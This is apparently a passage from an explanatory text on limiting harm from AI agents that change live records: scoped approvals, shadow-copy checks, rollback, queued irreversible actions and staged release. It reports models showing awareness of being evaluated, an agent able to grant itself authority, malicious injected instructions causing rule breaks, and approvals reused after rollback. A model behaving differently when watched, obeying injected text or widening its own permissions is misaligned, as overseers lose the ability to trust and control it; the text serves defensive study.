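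For these forecasts, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models. If the simulated environment halves the failure rate for both models, the error cancels and the predicted change is still right. The error doesn't cancel if the models react differently to the same flaw, for instance because only one detects that it is in a simulation.

Models' awareness of being evaluated is a concern for the newest results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned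 being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That reduces the concern, but it doesn't rule out awareness that neither model put into words.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the zero-failure formula, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 tasks for each model, assuming the tasks are independent and representative and the monitor would recognise such a plan. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

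Old conversations become less representative when a model gains new abilities, because people ask it to do things they never asked of its predecessor. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. If the account-closing agent gains the ability to issue refunds, 1,000 clean simulations of last year's jobs will include no refunds, and the company will have to guess how customers will use refunds in order to write new test jobs.

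## Approving, undoing and releasing in stages

If a company can't make a preview reliable, it can still limit the damage from a bad live run. It can narrow what the manager approves, make the agent's actions reversible, or have the agent do a small part of the job, then check the result before letting it continue.

### What an approval covers

A manager who approves a preview might be approving a written summary, a list of exact actions, or a limit on effects. The table shows which surprises each kind of approval would stop in the dormant accounts example, assuming a program outside the agent enforces the approval when each account closes.

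| Surprise in the live run | Words: "close the dormant accounts" | List: these 50 account numbers | Limit: "at most 50 accounts, none active this month" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores payments and picks customers who pay monthly | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if payments count as activity |
| A faulty search returns 5,000 accounts | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped after 50 |
| The agent picks 50 customers who last ordered two months ago | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
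| One of the 50 customers signs in before the commit | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped for that account |
| Each closure sends a final invoice | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The company can enforce both the list and the limit, which would leave only the invoices uncovered. A stricter limit, such as "change the account status and nothing else", would cover the invoices too, but only if the program enforcing it can monitor the billing service.

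A list is less useful for large jobs because nobody will read 5,000 account numbers. Even with 50 accounts, the manager needs to see each customer's last activity to judge whether the account belongs on the list. A limit stays short however large the job is. The manager can still learn what the job is for from the summary in words, but a program can't enforce "dormant" until somebody defines it.

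### Checking effects on a shadow copy

To enforce a limit on effects, a program has to work out what a call would do before the call takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of doing this in simulated medical evacuations. Its program keeps a world model, a record of where everything is and who has authorised what. When the agent proposes a call, the program applies it to a shadow copy of this model and allows the real call only if the result complies with the rules.

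In the main experiment, a planner had to get an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility as fast as possible, without knowing which facilities could lawfully receive it. Over 400 episodes, the planner broke the rules in 77% without the check and in none with it. Deliveries fell from 100% to 85%, but in all 60 failed episodes no permitted facility was reachable, so refusal was the right outcome. In the other 248 episodes with a refusal, the planner found a permitted solution. The check added a median of two tool calls.

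This planner was a fixed program, not a language model. In another test, a small language model received input containing a malicious instruction. It broke the rules in 6 of 12 runs without the check and in none of 12 with it. The check also refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when there was no malicious instruction, so it could slow down a lot of legitimate work.

The zero violations are less impressive than they look, because the planner was acting in the simulated world that the shadow copy duplicated, so the copy couldn't be wrong about a consequence in the way that a model of a real company's systems could. The method also assumes that every consequential call goes through the check, that the program detects every relevant change, and that it can identify who issued each authorisation. Kekatos and colleagues found and fixed two problems in their own system that broke these assumptions.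 Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check, and the agent could grant itself the authority it needed.

The program also needs to track earlier actions, because closing a 51st account looks like any other closure unless the program has counted the first 50. In a test, a simpler guardrail that checked each call separately missed six of nine attacks and interfered with three of nine legitimate tasks. The full system made no mistakes in its strictest setting, though the researchers had designed the attacks around their own rules.

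### Snapshots, branches and compensating actions

A bad approval does less harm if somebody can undo the result. Caper, the system described at the start, undoes a command by restoring a snapshot of the agent's working environment. A program can also use a snapshot to create a separate copy, called a branch, where the agent tries another approach, and then keep whichever copy turned out better.

Most outside services don't let a customer restore a snapshot. The alternative is a compensating action, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as reopening a closed account. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to use these for long database jobs. They called a job a saga if it consists of smaller steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that can each take effect separately. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$, though the last may not need one. The system guarantees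 that it will complete one of two sequences:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \quad\text{or}\quad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

If the agent closes 20 accounts and then has to abandon the job, the program reopens the 20th, then the 19th, and so on back to the first.

Compensation doesn't always restore the earlier state, and sometimes it shouldn't. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and a job adds one. To undo that, the job should subtract one from the current number, because setting it back to 80 would erase any reservations other people had made since.

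Compensation can also fail. If the compensating step has a bug, it will probably fail the same way when run again, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative version ready or asking a programmer to repair it. The system may also need to save information before the original action so that it can undo it later. Lyu and colleagues have each tool prepare its own reversal before acting, so a tool that deletes a database first copies its contents.

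### Planarian

In September 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combined snapshots with compensating actions. Their system, Planarian, saves the agent's sandbox and the changes it has made to outside services as a single "statepoint". It works as follows:

1. To take a snapshot, Planarian pauses the sandbox, saves the files and memory that have changed, and notes how many outside calls the agent has made.
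2. Later calls to a database go through a proxy, an intermediary program. The proxy saves the affected rows, runs the agent's command and records which rows changed. It refuses any call that it can't make reversible.
3. To roll back, the proxy reverses the database changes made since the snapshot, latest first, and Planarian restores the sandbox.
4. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, and Planarian adds a note about the restored state and what happened after it last time.

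The snapshots add little time because Planarian takes most of them while the agent is waiting for its model. They added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian also rolled back the database, the overhead was 3%. Rollback can also improve results. A game-playing agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as one without Planarian, and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Some of this gain probably came from the way snapshots changed the games' timing, since an agent with snapshots but no rollback also scored higher than the one without Planarian.

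Guo and colleagues have built the proxy only for SQL databases. They also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent reads or writes, which is false for a live customer database. If a customer corrected their address after the agent closed the account, restoring the old row could erase the correction, just as resetting the number of reservations would erase other people's bookings.

Few systems for agents offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *DART* (2026), a newer design, does not roll back past an irreversible action, or when later completed work depends on what it would undo. The second case would arise if the company had already given a closed account's username to someone else.

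### Messages, payments and secrets

Some actions can't be fully undone. An apology doesn't make a customer forget a mistaken email, and a refund is a second payment that may arrive too late. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's medical history. Leaks are also easy to overlook, because an agent can reveal a secret in the text of a web search. *Cordon* therefore treats network requests, like messages, as outside effects.

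The usual solution is to hold back irreversible actions until the rest of the job has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that runs reversible calls immediately but queues emails and payments. They tested it on jobs that had to be abandoned, where none of the 500 emails should have gone out. Of these, 400 went out with compensating actions alone, 200 with restoring a checkpoint and retrying, and none with Atomix. In separate trials, Atomix delivered all 500 valid emails.

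The result depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix let out 300 of the 500 emails. Queueing also makes the agent continue without the real reply, so it won't learn that an address is invalid until the rest of the job is finished. If the job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and Atomix can't prevent this.

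### Undoing only one side

A rollback can create a new problem if it restores the agent but not the outside system. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes while fetching the receipt. The framework restores the agent to a point before the payment, so the agent has no record of paying and pays Bob again.

Banks and other services normally prevent this by having the caller attach a unique identifier to each request. If the service receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result without repeating the action. An ordinary program reuses the identifier when it retries, but the restored agent made up a new one, so the simulated bank treated the second request as a new payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

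The identifier should therefore come from the surrounding program, which should save it where a rollback can't erase it. For example, the program could build it from the approval, the account number and the action, so every attempt to refund account 20817 under approval 3 has the same identifier. This prevents a second refund, but not a first refund of the wrong amount.

Recording an action before taking it, instead of afterwards, doesn't prevent recovery failures. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, set up 96 jobs involving payments, messages and changes to resources, and interrupted each between the action and the record of it. Recovery failed in 90 jobs when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the record came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. These rates are high because the researchers interrupted every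 job at the worst moment. In a broader test of 1,735 runs, an outside action was missing from the restored agent's records in only 2.3%, but few of those tasks involved lasting outside actions.

If a mail service doesn't accept identifiers, the program may have no record after a crash of whether a message went out. It then has to check the sent mail or ask a person. If neither is possible, the company has to decide whether sending the message twice or not at all would do less harm. Sending a reminder twice is usually better than not sending it, but the opposite may be true of a payment.

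Rollback can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe a manager who approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both trials where the service checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals, which the rollback couldn't change.

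### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a small part of the real job. The agent closes one account, someone compares the result with the preview, and the agent continues only if the two match. Software companies similarly use canary releases, which give a new version to a small share of users first. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests starting with about 10% of live traffic for business AI systems, because a change can do well on a test set and still fail on unusual real documents.

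In the dormant accounts example, the first closure would reveal the final invoice if someone checked the billing system. No sandbox could establish this, because the closure uses the real permissions, data and connected services. The closure can also reveal problems that exist only while a change is under way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and computer systems, notes that a change can be correct once complete but unsafe while in progress. For example, a customer might be unable to withdraw money between the closure and the final payment.

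The first account is much less likely to reveal a rare problem. Suppose that four of the 50 customers are owed refunds that they would lose. If the agent starts with $m$ accounts chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{50-m}{4}}{\binom{50}{4}}$$

This is 8% for one account, 35% for five and 60% for ten. The manager can improve on this by choosing varied accounts for the first stage, such as a business account and one that holds money, but that helps only with differences somebody has thought of.

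Delayed harm is harder to catch. If a refund bounces a week after the closure, a manager who waits an hour will see nothing wrong. Waiting a week would reveal the bounce, but by then the list is out of date. At the earlier rate of one return every two years per customer, the chance that at least one of the other 49 customers comes back during that week is about 37%, compared with 0.2% during the 40-minute approval. A conditional write would protect those customers. Some problems appear only at scale. For example, a billing service might handle one closure but fail when 50,000 arrive together.

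Longer waits also make comparisons less reliable. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that conditions can shift while a company compares the new version with the old one. If complaints rise during the week, the cause might be the closures or an unrelated price increase. Comparing the closed accounts with similar open ones would help, though not much if the first stage included only one account.

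The company should decide in advance what result would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, a manager who has already planned the closures may be tempted to explain away a surprising invoice. The paper also treats a version that changes during the trial as a new candidate, so if the company rewrites the agent's instructions after the first invoice, it should restart the trial with one account.

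For agents that change records, the paper suggests that approving each action or running the agent without live effects may be better than a live trial. This seems right when the first mistake could be severe. If an agent orders medication, for example, a wrong dose should be caught before it reaches a patient.

### Comparing the costs

The three approaches have different costs, and each leaves some harms uncovered.

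| Approach | Work beforehand | Cost during the job | Harm it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on effects | Writing the rules and a world model | Refused calls and some unfinished jobs | Effects outside the world model |
| Undoing | Preparing a reversal for every tool | 1–3% more time with Planarian | Messages, payments and disclosed secrets |
| Staged release | Choosing the stages and stop conditions | Waiting and repeated reviews | Harm to the first customers, and rare or delayed harm |

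Describing each tool correctly is a bigger burden than computing time. The shadow-copy check took about five millionths of a second per call, not counting the time used by the agent's own model, but developers also have to write code for each tool. Atomix needs about 17 lines per tool, while two older methods that also held back every invalid email needed 30 and 50. This is manageable for a company with ten tools, but harder for an agent that can use any website.

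Staged release needs the least preparation, so it's often worth doing even when the preview looks good. If wrongly closing the accounts would cost $20,000 and the manager's time costs $20, as before, a review after the first closure is worth the money when the chance of a fault affecting every account is above about 0.1%. This assumes that the review would reveal the fault and that the delay costs nothing. A fault would still harm the first customer, but the company can reduce that harm by starting with an account whose owner has agreed to the test and by having the reopening procedure ready before the agent closes it.
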